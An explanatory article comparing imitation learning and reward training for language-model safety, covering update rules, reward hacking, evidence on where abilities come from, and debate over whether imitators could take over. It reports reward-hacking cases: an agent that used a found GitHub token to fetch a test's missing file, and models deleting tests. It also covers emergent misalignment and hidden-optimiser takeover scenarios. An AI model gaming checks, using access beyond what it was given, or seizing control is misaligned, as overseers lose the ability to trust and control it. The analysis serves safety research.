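# Are capabilities learned by imitation safer than those learned from environment reward?

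## Two ways to train a skill, and what it means for one to be safer

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. It learns skills in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, developers train the model to reproduce the behaviour in data such as web pages, code and worked answers. In *reward training*, the model attempts tasks, an environment or automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward training is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from scores for its own actions.

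A model can learn the same skill by imitation or from reward. For example, it can learn to repair software from thousands of recorded repairs, or by trying repairs until the tests pass. Researchers disagree about whether the route matters for safety. Some suspect that much of the danger of powerful AI comes from training against a score, because this reinforces whatever raises the score, including deception. Others reply that imitation also produces a system whose internal workings nobody can read, and that a useful agent needs much the same risky abilities however it learned them. The comparison is only meaningful between equally capable models, because a weak model will do less harm than a strong one however each was trained.

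### The stages of training

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents each stage of training for six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). *Pretraining* comes first and uses most of the computing power. The largest model learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then trained with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of AI agents using tools. A model at this point, before any reward training, is called a *base model*.

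The team then used reward to train five copies of the model, each on one domain: search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included admitting ignorance). Each copy worked in an environment such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and the update made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five copies into one model and finished with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is next-token prediction again, but on chosen examples of the desired behaviour.

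Other developers order the stages differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1, the model that made reward-trained reasoning famous, went through a small round of SFT, then reward training, then SFT on the reward-trained model's own best outputs, then more reward training. Two of the six K2 models had no reward training of their own. Even pretraining no longer means learning only from people, since about 10 trillion tokens of K2's pretraining text are synthetic.

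### The two update rules

Pretraining and SFT use the same rule. Write $x$ for the prompt or preceding text, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the $T$ tokens that follow it in the data. Write $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

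which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. One training step lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \text{ from the data.}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this token more likely. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size.

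In reward training the model first writes $M$ attempts of its own, $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$, and a checker gives attempt $i$ a score $r_i$. The step is then a policy gradient ("policy" being the RL word for a model's probabilities over actions):

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid x, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big), \qquad y^{(i)} \text{ from the model.}$$

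Here $t$ runs over the tokens of each attempt, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which measures how much better attempt $i$ did than the others in its group. A common recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean score from $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 8 of 32 attempts pass and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token the model wrote in a passing attempt becomes more likely, including those that had nothing to do with passing. If all 32 attempts score the same, the group provides no training signal, and the K2 Team discards it. The team's actual rule adds some engineering corrections, for instance for attempts that a slightly out-of-date copy of the model wrote.

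The two rules use the same gradient term. Davis and Recht (2025) observe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most RL on language models "looks like supervised learning", except that the model being trained generates the outputs.

### Matching frequencies and maximising scores

The two rules have different best solutions, and much of the safety argument turns on this. As *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) puts it for SFT, imitation minimises the *KL divergence* between the source of the data and the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a data source $p$ and a model $\pi$ it is

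$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it has base 2. It is zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere. So the best possible imitator gives each behaviour the frequency it has in the data. If 95 of every 100 programmers in the data fix a bug and 5 delete the failing test, the best imitator deletes the test 5% of the time.

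Reward training maximises the expected score, $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the highest score available, and it reaches that score only when all the probability is on top-scoring behaviour. If honest fixes pass the tests 80% of the time and deleting the test always passes, the best reward-trained model deletes the test every time, regardless of the original 95 to 5 split.

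Ties complicate this a little. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works through scores that are only ever 0 or 1. In a toy example a base model has five possible outputs with probabilities 10, 22, 18, 25 and 25%, and only the first three are valid. One natural solution drops the invalid outputs and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest: 20, 44 and 36%. But a model that produces the first output every time earns the same perfect score, and the plain reward objective does not separate the two. In practice the process tends to favour concentration. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that in an idealised setting the push an outcome receives is its advantage times its current probability, so of two equally good outcomes the commoner one pulls ahead. (The pull weakens as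 low-scoring outcomes disappear.)

These claims describe optima, and no real training run reaches either one. The contrast also depends on how answers are scored. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts the probability the model gave to its answer, which penalizes overconfidence. The optimum of that reward is the true distribution, as in imitation.

### Names for the misconduct

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of a goal without achieving what its author meant. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing.

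*Reward hacking* is specification gaming that exploits a flaw in the reward or in the way the task is checked. A student who notices that the teacher reads only the last line, and writes the correct answer under a page of nonsense, is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) makes roughly the same distinction, keeping the narrower term for exploits that target the measurement. In an example from the K2 report, an agent had to recover a damaged database but accidentally destroyed the log file it needed. It found an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, located the test's public repository, wrote "Jackpot!" in its notes, and fetched the missing file from there.

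Formal definitions compare two rewards, the proxy used in training and the true one that the designers care about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. It also proves that, if any policy is possible, raising the proxy is guaranteed never to lower the true reward only if one of the two is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a trained policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy did. So a coding agent that cheats on one task in twenty, but does the other nineteen far better than before, may well pass the *Correlated Proxies* test, while Thaman's benchmark would flag it. The behavioural definition is better for judging safety, because the one cheated task may be the one that causes harm.

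*Reward-seeking* means basing behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. A reward-seeking model doesn't necessarily cheat, since it behaves well whenever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to imitate examples of insecure code, without using a reward score. The model then misbehaved in ways unrelated to coding, such as claiming that humans should be enslaved.

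### Methods that mix the two

In learning from human preferences, developers show people pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer, and use that model to score the attempts. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses such a stage for open-ended writing, where no program can check quality. The scores update the model being trained through the policy gradient, so it can learn to exploit errors in the reward model or in people's judgments. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the human judges. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cites noise in the learned reward model as a reason to avoid the method wherever a program can check the answers.

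In another mixture, the model writes many attempts, a checker discards the failures, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places several well-known methods, such as STaR and ReST, in this category. Davis and Recht show that this method behaves like reward training, even though it uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss of imitation. A standard version approximately maximises the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer, while GRPO approximately maximises a different increasing function of that probability. If the model is flexible enough, both objectives are maximised by putting all probability on answers that the checker marks correct. So if the checker passes attempts that delete tests, the model can learn to delete tests.

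*Distillation* trains one model by imitation on the outputs of another. The K2 Team generated its SFT examples mainly with two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. In such a case, the student learns to match the frequencies of the teacher's outputs, which reward training may have shaped. The teacher's outputs can also contain small oddities. In one snapshot of the team's synthetic data, 9.2% of examples mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level that no instruction had set, and the team had to filter them out. Whether a student can gain a reward-trained model's ability without its faults by imitating it is a separate question.

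### Can each be rewritten as the other?

If the rules share a gradient, a critic can say that the distinction is only notation. There are proofs to back this up. *GFT* (2026) derives SFT as a special case of RL with a sparse reward, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects the two through a reward-weighted form of regression. The core of the derivation is one line. For a single demonstration $y^*$,

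$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

The left side is the imitation update. The right side is a policy gradient averaged over the model's own attempts ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average). The reward is 1 if the attempt reproduces the demonstration token for token and 0 otherwise, divided by the probability of the attempt.

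The algebra is correct, and it is a good reason not to assume a method is dangerous because it is called RL. An RL run that scores only closeness to human demonstrations would share most of imitation's properties. But on the right side, an attempt earns reward only by matching something already in the data, whereas a real environment rewards anything that passes, even if no one has done it before. The division by $\pi_\theta$ cancels the advantage that common outcomes would otherwise have, which keeps imitation at the data's frequencies.

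Even after the rewriting, the two methods differ in where the text comes from and what selects it. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) points out that in SFT the training distribution does not depend on the current model, and the dataset alone determines what it covers. In reward training the model generates its own examples, so a rare trick that earns reward can appear more often in the next batch.

| Method | Who writes the text | What makes a text more likely |
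|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and SFT on human examples | Mostly people | Being in the data |
| Distillation | Another model | Being in the teacher's output |
| SFT on the model's own successes | The model itself | Passing a checker |
| Learning from human preferences | The model itself | Pleasing a model of human judgement |
| Reward training | The model itself | Scoring well in an environment |

### Three meanings of "safer"

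People who call imitation safer may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

The most measurable sense of "safer" is a lower rate of misconduct at equal ability, counted by giving two models the same tasks. In the K2 audit, a judge model flagged 24 (4.8%) of 500 passing attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, as reward hacking. All 24 fell on 10 of the 89 tasks, so a different choice of tasks could have given a very different figure. Matching ability is harder than counting misconduct. The audited model passed 37.8% of attempts at the end of its next-token training on curated text and 70.2% on release, so comparing cheating rates at those two points would confuse the effect of the training method with the effect of skill. A weaker model might cheat less because it cannot find the loophole, or more because it cannot do the task honestly.

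A stronger requirement is a bound on the worst behaviour, such as a guarantee that the model never takes any action more than ten times as often as the people in its data do. A measured average can't establish such a bound. A model that misbehaves once in a million requests and answers a billion requests a day misbehaves a thousand times a day, and the rate doesn't show how bad the worst of those cases is. Only an argument about the training itself can support a bound, and the obvious place to look for one is the way imitation trains a model to match how often people take each action.

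The remaining sense of "safer" is that failures are easier to foresee. The K2 report contains an example from each kind of training. In the terminal sessions that the team used for SFT, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that came after the screen had stopped changing. Earlier training data in terminal format contained 446 such turns and no waits. Anyone who had counted these examples could have guessed that the released model would wait when the terminal stalls, as it does. Reading demonstrations would not have predicted the problem that arose during reward training. The team put a GitHub token into the practice environments so that agents could make more requests, and through an oversight the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks.

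People can't always foresee what a model will learn by imitation, either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model only on number sequences written by a misaligned model. They first removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model could still become misaligned, even though a person checking the data would have seen only harmless numbers.

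## How much of a model's ability comes from each kind of training

Today's large models learn from both imitation and reward, so what we can infer about either method from their behaviour depends on how much each contributed. Good behaviour from a model that got nearly all its ability from imitation is weak evidence about future models that learn more from reward. The same behaviour from a model that got most of its ability from reward training suggests that heavy reward training can be safe. If a small amount of reward training is enough to make a model cheat, larger amounts are a bigger worry, and some people who expect reward training to produce ruthless behaviour think this is already happening. The share of ability that comes from reward training also affects how much ability developers would lose by giving it up.

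### A loss on every token, one score per attempt

The argument that imitation accounts for a large share of a model's ability starts with how much information each kind of training provides. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, whereas a pass-or-fail checker gives one result per attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. Toby Ord quantifies the difference in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. But a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a check, he takes GPT-4 to have about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and about $10^{13}$ training tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

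A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 1 when $p$ is 50% and only 0.08 when $p$ is 1%. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, so a score there provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long agent tasks, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. Dividing 3 bits by these two figures gives ratios of about 30,000 and 3 million. Ord's headline estimate is that the information available per hour of training falls by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

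On these figures, if a developer split computing time equally between the two methods, reward might provide only 0.01% of the information. In July 2026 people were still using this argument, and the mostly readable written reasoning of models, to conclude that most of a language model's ability comes from imitation.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less. He also notes that a checker that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit, and that some information is far more useful than the rest. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment, for example, is of very little use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to related claims by Ord, adds that there is little data on scaling up reward training, and that the method has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models o1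 and o3.

Another problem with the argument is that a single bit can change the parameters a lot, because a passing result reinforces every token in the attempt. So a 30,000-fold difference in information does not imply a 30,000-fold difference in how much the model changes.

### Bits of selection

Another way to divide the credit is to measure how much each training stage raises the model's chance of success. Raising that chance from $p_0$ to $p_1$ takes $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$ "bits of selection", one for each doubling.

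Take a task with a single correct answer, 20 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An untrained model that picks tokens at random succeeds with probability $(10^{-5})^{20} = 10^{-100}$. Suppose imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reward training then raises it to 90%:

$$\log_2 \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 10 \text{ bits}.$$

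Measured in bits, imitation accounts for 97% of the model's ability, even though the last ten bits, which come from environment reward, turn a model that almost always fails into one that almost always succeeds.

Imitation still contributes far more than reward on longer tasks. Suppose a task needs 20 such steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is $10^{-20}$. If reward training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. Reward has then contributed about 65 bits, compared with nearly 6,600 from imitation. But the trained model can now complete a task that the base model would never have completed in any feasible number of attempts, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

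This measure is weak because it assigns most of the bits to things nobody disputes. A model that writes fluent English but solves no problems already has many of the 322 bits. The largest K2 model's rise from 37.8% to 70.2% on terminal tasks adds only 0.9 bits because the measure is logarithmic, but a user would not consider that gain negligible.

### Few bits, well aimed

One reply to the information argument, also from July 2026, is that reward training supplies few bits but they are about the task, whereas most of what pretraining supplies is about other things. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each training step used 128 problems with 8 attempts at each, so ten steps produced 10,240 pass-or-fail results, or at most 10,240 bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplies as much in about 3,400 tokens, a few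 pages of text. Yet reward training can bring visible gains in as few as ten steps, which nobody would expect from a few more pages of web text.

Fine-tuning a model on its own successes is also hard to explain if ability depends on the number of bits in the training signal. It has a loss on every token, yet in practice it tends to do worse than a policy gradient. But a few well-targeted bits are enough only when the model is already close to success, so reward training could not teach a language model English from scratch in any reasonable time.

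A more serious objection for safety is that goals and dispositions may need very little information. A model that has read the work of both honest and dishonest programmers can imitate either, and in principle one bit is enough to determine which kind it will be. Ten bits can pick out one character from about a thousand. Place names, dates and recipes take up a lot of information but have almost nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous.

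Pretraining shapes goals too. A base model may well continue "I'm cold" with a plan to fetch a coat, and once the model has tools, such a continuation becomes an action towards a recognisably human goal. But the bit count doesn't limit how quickly reward training can change these tendencies. The information argument is therefore much better evidence about the source of a model's knowledge than about the source of its goals.

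### Can the base model already do it?

Experiments can test more directly whether reward training only makes existing abilities more reliable. If it does, the base model should be able to solve the same problems, given enough tries. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

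Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, coding and questions about images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With one attempt, the reward-trained versions did better. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k=128$. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

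A model given hundreds of attempts could reach some right answers by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was valid throughout. The pattern was the same for code, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. The base model also gave the reward-trained model's answers about as much probability as its own more likely answers, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

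*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of solutions during reward training to problems that the base model rarely solves. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is reward training with an automatic checker.) If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of 8 attempts contains a success only 4% of the time. The problem therefore usually provides no training signal, while training on other problems keeps changing the model's behavior. If that training happens to cut the success rate to one in 2,000, pass@256 on the problem drops from 72% to 12%. In a test with 3,000 prompts, keeping the model close to its base on such problems preserved the rare solutions.

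In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of imitation to reward training. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reward training. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model whether the two were given few or many attempts per problem. In these small models, imitating a stronger teacher added abilities that reward training alone did not.

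The main contrary evidence comes from ProRL, a training method that Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on reward for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. Training kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically reset. On some tasks, the starting model failed every sampled attempt, while the trained model always passed. They concluded that reward training can discover solution methods that the starting model lacks. That may be right, but the starting model's failures don't prove it, because a model that is fairly good at every step of a long task can still fail every sampled attempt, as the 20-step example shows.

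*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, retested the ProRL models with far more samples. The team allowed up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles, then counted the problems each model could solve before and after reward training.

| Model after reward training | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
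|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more solvable problems than it gained. On the 2024 AIME, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, and the ProRL model solved 83.3%. ProRL still gained 48 problems, 39 of them outside mathematics. It lost 7% of the problems its starting model could solve, while the two larger models, with 14 billion parameters each, lost only about 1%.

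ProRL started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the model had already learned, by imitation, reasoning that reward training had shaped. The retest therefore measures what more reward training adds to such a model, not what it adds to a model trained only to imitate people.

### What changes in the answers

Token-level comparisons show that reward training needs to change only a small share of a model's predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with those of two reward-trained versions, using answers that the trained versions wrote. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, a cautious recipe, and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, which permits larger changes.

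The researchers then let the base model write answers to the 2024 AIME, but took the next token from the reward-trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. With SimpleRL as the trained model, an average of 38 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched SimpleRL's own accuracy. Matching the stronger DAPO model's 44% took about 280 substitutions. In the reverse experiment, substituting 29 tokens from the base model into SimpleRL's answers was enough to erase SimpleRL's gain. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's first choice was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

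The reward-trained model mostly chooses tokens that the base model might also have chosen. But the probabilities of these choices multiply, so a series of steps that each look ordinary can lead to a course of action that the base model would practically never take. If the base model gave each of 280 substituted tokens a one-in-three chance, it would make that whole series of choices about once in $10^{134}$ answers. Many other series also lead to right answers, which is how the base model still gets 8% right.

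Evidence from inside the models is compatible with this. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of move, such as checking a step, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector that made the base model perform that move when added to its internal activity. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add and when. If the base model can already perform these moves and lacks only the ability to time them, the hybrid should score close to the reasoning model.

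For four reward-trained models, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap on mathematics problems while steering only 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models that had learned to reason by distillation, it closed 11%. The researchers conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Only two of the comparisons match models of the same size, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Meng and colleagues' results are consistent with this conclusion. Starting from the same base model, SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions than reward training did.

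The distilled models' skills are harder to attribute to one kind of training because their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with reward. Someone worried about the effects of reward training should probably count a skill learned from R1 as partly reward-trained, even if the student was never trained with reward.

Chess allows a cleaner test, because researchers can start from human play alone. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic lines of analysis, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but also reinforced some wrong ones. On average, reward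 training only strengthened what the models had already learned, but in some of the hardest cases it did more than that.

### Larger models and more reward training

The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and most had far less reward training than a leading commercial model gets. Developers rarely publish how much reward training they use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives a full breakdown for one set of models, in which reward training took about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of the total. That percentage overstates reward training's share of the calculations, because writing out attempts uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assumes that reward training achieves 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15 to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, 17% of the hours would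 be about 9% of the calculations.

According to Digital Applied, a marketing firm, the makers of the coding tool Cursor scaled up reward training twentyfold for their Composer 1.5 model without changing the pretrained model. The firm reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining. If the report is right, the common view of reward training as a small addition to pretraining no longer fits every model, at least when measured by compute.

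Industry trends also suggest a larger role for reward than the small experiments do. The newsletter SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, states that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of gains came from post-training. But post-training also includes fine-tuning on chosen examples, so reward did not produce all of those gains. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, only that September, so reward training is unlikely to explain the whole change.

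The older results may only partly apply to newer training runs. At any scale, a model learns nothing from reward when every attempt fails. But a longer run makes more attempts, and each success can bring a harder problem within reach, so the boundary that Yue and colleagues measured after short runs may not hold after long ones. They suggest larger runs and many-step interaction with an environment as ways past it, and developers now use both. The finding most likely to hold is that reward training depends heavily on what the model already knew.

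That dependence also makes a single percentage hard to defend. In the chess experiments, a model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reward training. The best share of the total budget to give to reward training rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss also led to better results from reward training in a commercial coding model. If better imitation makes each hour of reward training more productive, some of the final ability comes from the combination and can't be credited to either method alone.

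## The argument that an imitator stays within human behaviour

A model that imitated people perfectly would do only what people do, and no more often than they do it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, build on this idea to argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They consider reinforcement learners that plan over the long term a real extinction risk, and want regulators to restrict those systems and regulate imitators less strictly.

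### The premises

Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A model that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from any human, which would make it a very poor imitator. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably not do this. Cohen and Hutter add that training pushes an imitator towards a safe target, so the burden is on critics who predict extinction to show, with every step plausible, how training would miss that target.

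The premise about history is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one critic pointed out that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what a person with that ability would do. A defender replied that someone with $10 million has little reason to take big risks for $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. The critic guessed that more than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without others' consent if they could. Neither had any data. The critic still agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because their limited abilities would leave them without the power to do much harm.

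So the argument depends mostly on the premise that few people would accept extinction. That is plausible, since even a tyrant usually wants people to rule, but it doesn't rule out an imitator that seizes power and rules badly. Training also won't necessarily correct a behaviour that is easy to tell apart from a human's, because it penalises differences between the model and people only in the situations that the data cover. A takeover would look nothing like normal human behaviour, but if it first happens after training, nothing in training will have discouraged it.

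### Six stories about a hidden optimiser

In most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer, the model as a whole learns to imitate, but some part of it pursues a goal and eventually takes over the model's behaviour. Cohen and Hutter usually call this part a subagent.

**Attention Director.** *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that an oracle, a system that only answers questions, has to choose what to think about and which methods to use in order to answer well. Those choices have to serve a goal, even if the goal is only to answer well, and a powerful process with a goal slightly different from ours is dangerous. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators, the part of the model that directs its attention tries to take control of the world because more resources would help it predict people better.

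They reply that this subagent would have no reason to think its choices affect the world. In training, its choices have only changed a calculation that ends when the model outputs a prediction, and the simplest account of consequences that fits this experience ends there too. The subagent may know a lot about Earth, since it has to predict people who live there. But to plan, it must also work out what would happen on Earth if it chose differently, which takes extra machinery that prediction never requires. A hardware flaw could in principle let the calculation affect the outside world, but engineers build computers to prevent this, and a subagent that knows of no outside effects won't search for such a flaw.

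The argument is convincing for a model that only learns from fixed text, but less so for an agent, whose outputs change what it reads next. K2's pretraining data included records of agents using tools, and a model could learn from these that its outputs have effects.

**Rational Subroutine.** In 2023 Yudkowsky argued on Twitter that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must have that ability somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system wouldn't necessarily use that ability to take over. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose the model simulates someone who plans to manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments. The routine produces a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. To act for itself, the routine would need a different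 problem, in which the available actions are writing values into its own computer's memory. None of the people the model imitates face that problem. The reply succeeds even though developers now connect models to email and payment systems, because an accurate imitator would then carry out the kind of plan a person would make.

**Simplicity of Optimality.** Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, worries about imitation that is only nearly right. People plan, so a good imitator should learn to plan, but it won't plan exactly as humans do. For example, a person may look only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Krueger thinks people trust imitation learning too much because it gives the model no built-in reason to influence the world, when the model can still end up behaving as if it had one.

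In Cohen and Hutter's version of this worry, the model drifts towards unlimited planning because "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". They answer that nobody in the data behaves like an unlimited planner. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the wording is right. A model that predicted unlimited planning would be wrong about people, and training would correct it. Treating people as human in most situations and as perfect optimisers in a few would also be odd, because it is a more complicated account of the same data.

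When a commenter made much the same point, Krueger called it a very good argument but was undecided about how decisive it is. The argument applies to an ideal statistician, who checks every hypothesis against all the data. Krueger suspects that neural networks learn more through a series of "aha" moments. A network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, and it would be dangerous in between. This may not matter much in pretraining, because a half-trained model normally has no way to act and will learn those limits later. The worry is harder to dismiss for situations that the data rarely cover. If an office manager runs out of paper, a planner with human limits and one without them might well place the same order, so examples like this can't teach a model the difference. The two planners behave differently when they have much more power, but the data contain few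 examples of humans in that position.

**Character Destiny.** This argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, who considers it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In this scenario, a language model starts treating its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story until the AI takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter see no reason for a model to interpret the text this way when people wrote it, unless someone sets the story up deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, an agent whose maker told it to destroy humanity. Even then, the model is imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. They can describe a machine doing it, but typing that description into a live internet terminal would not make it happen.

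The reply works against extinction only because authors lack the ability to cause it, so it doesn't cover smaller harms that they can cause. An author who can program can write a command that deletes files, and the command works even if it was meant as fiction. Cohen and Hutter's claim that the AI reading is unlikely also fits today's products badly. A chatbot's instructions often tell it that it is an AI, and the conversation contains its own earlier outputs, so "an AI wrote this" is the correct reading. The model has learned how such a text continues partly from stories about AI.

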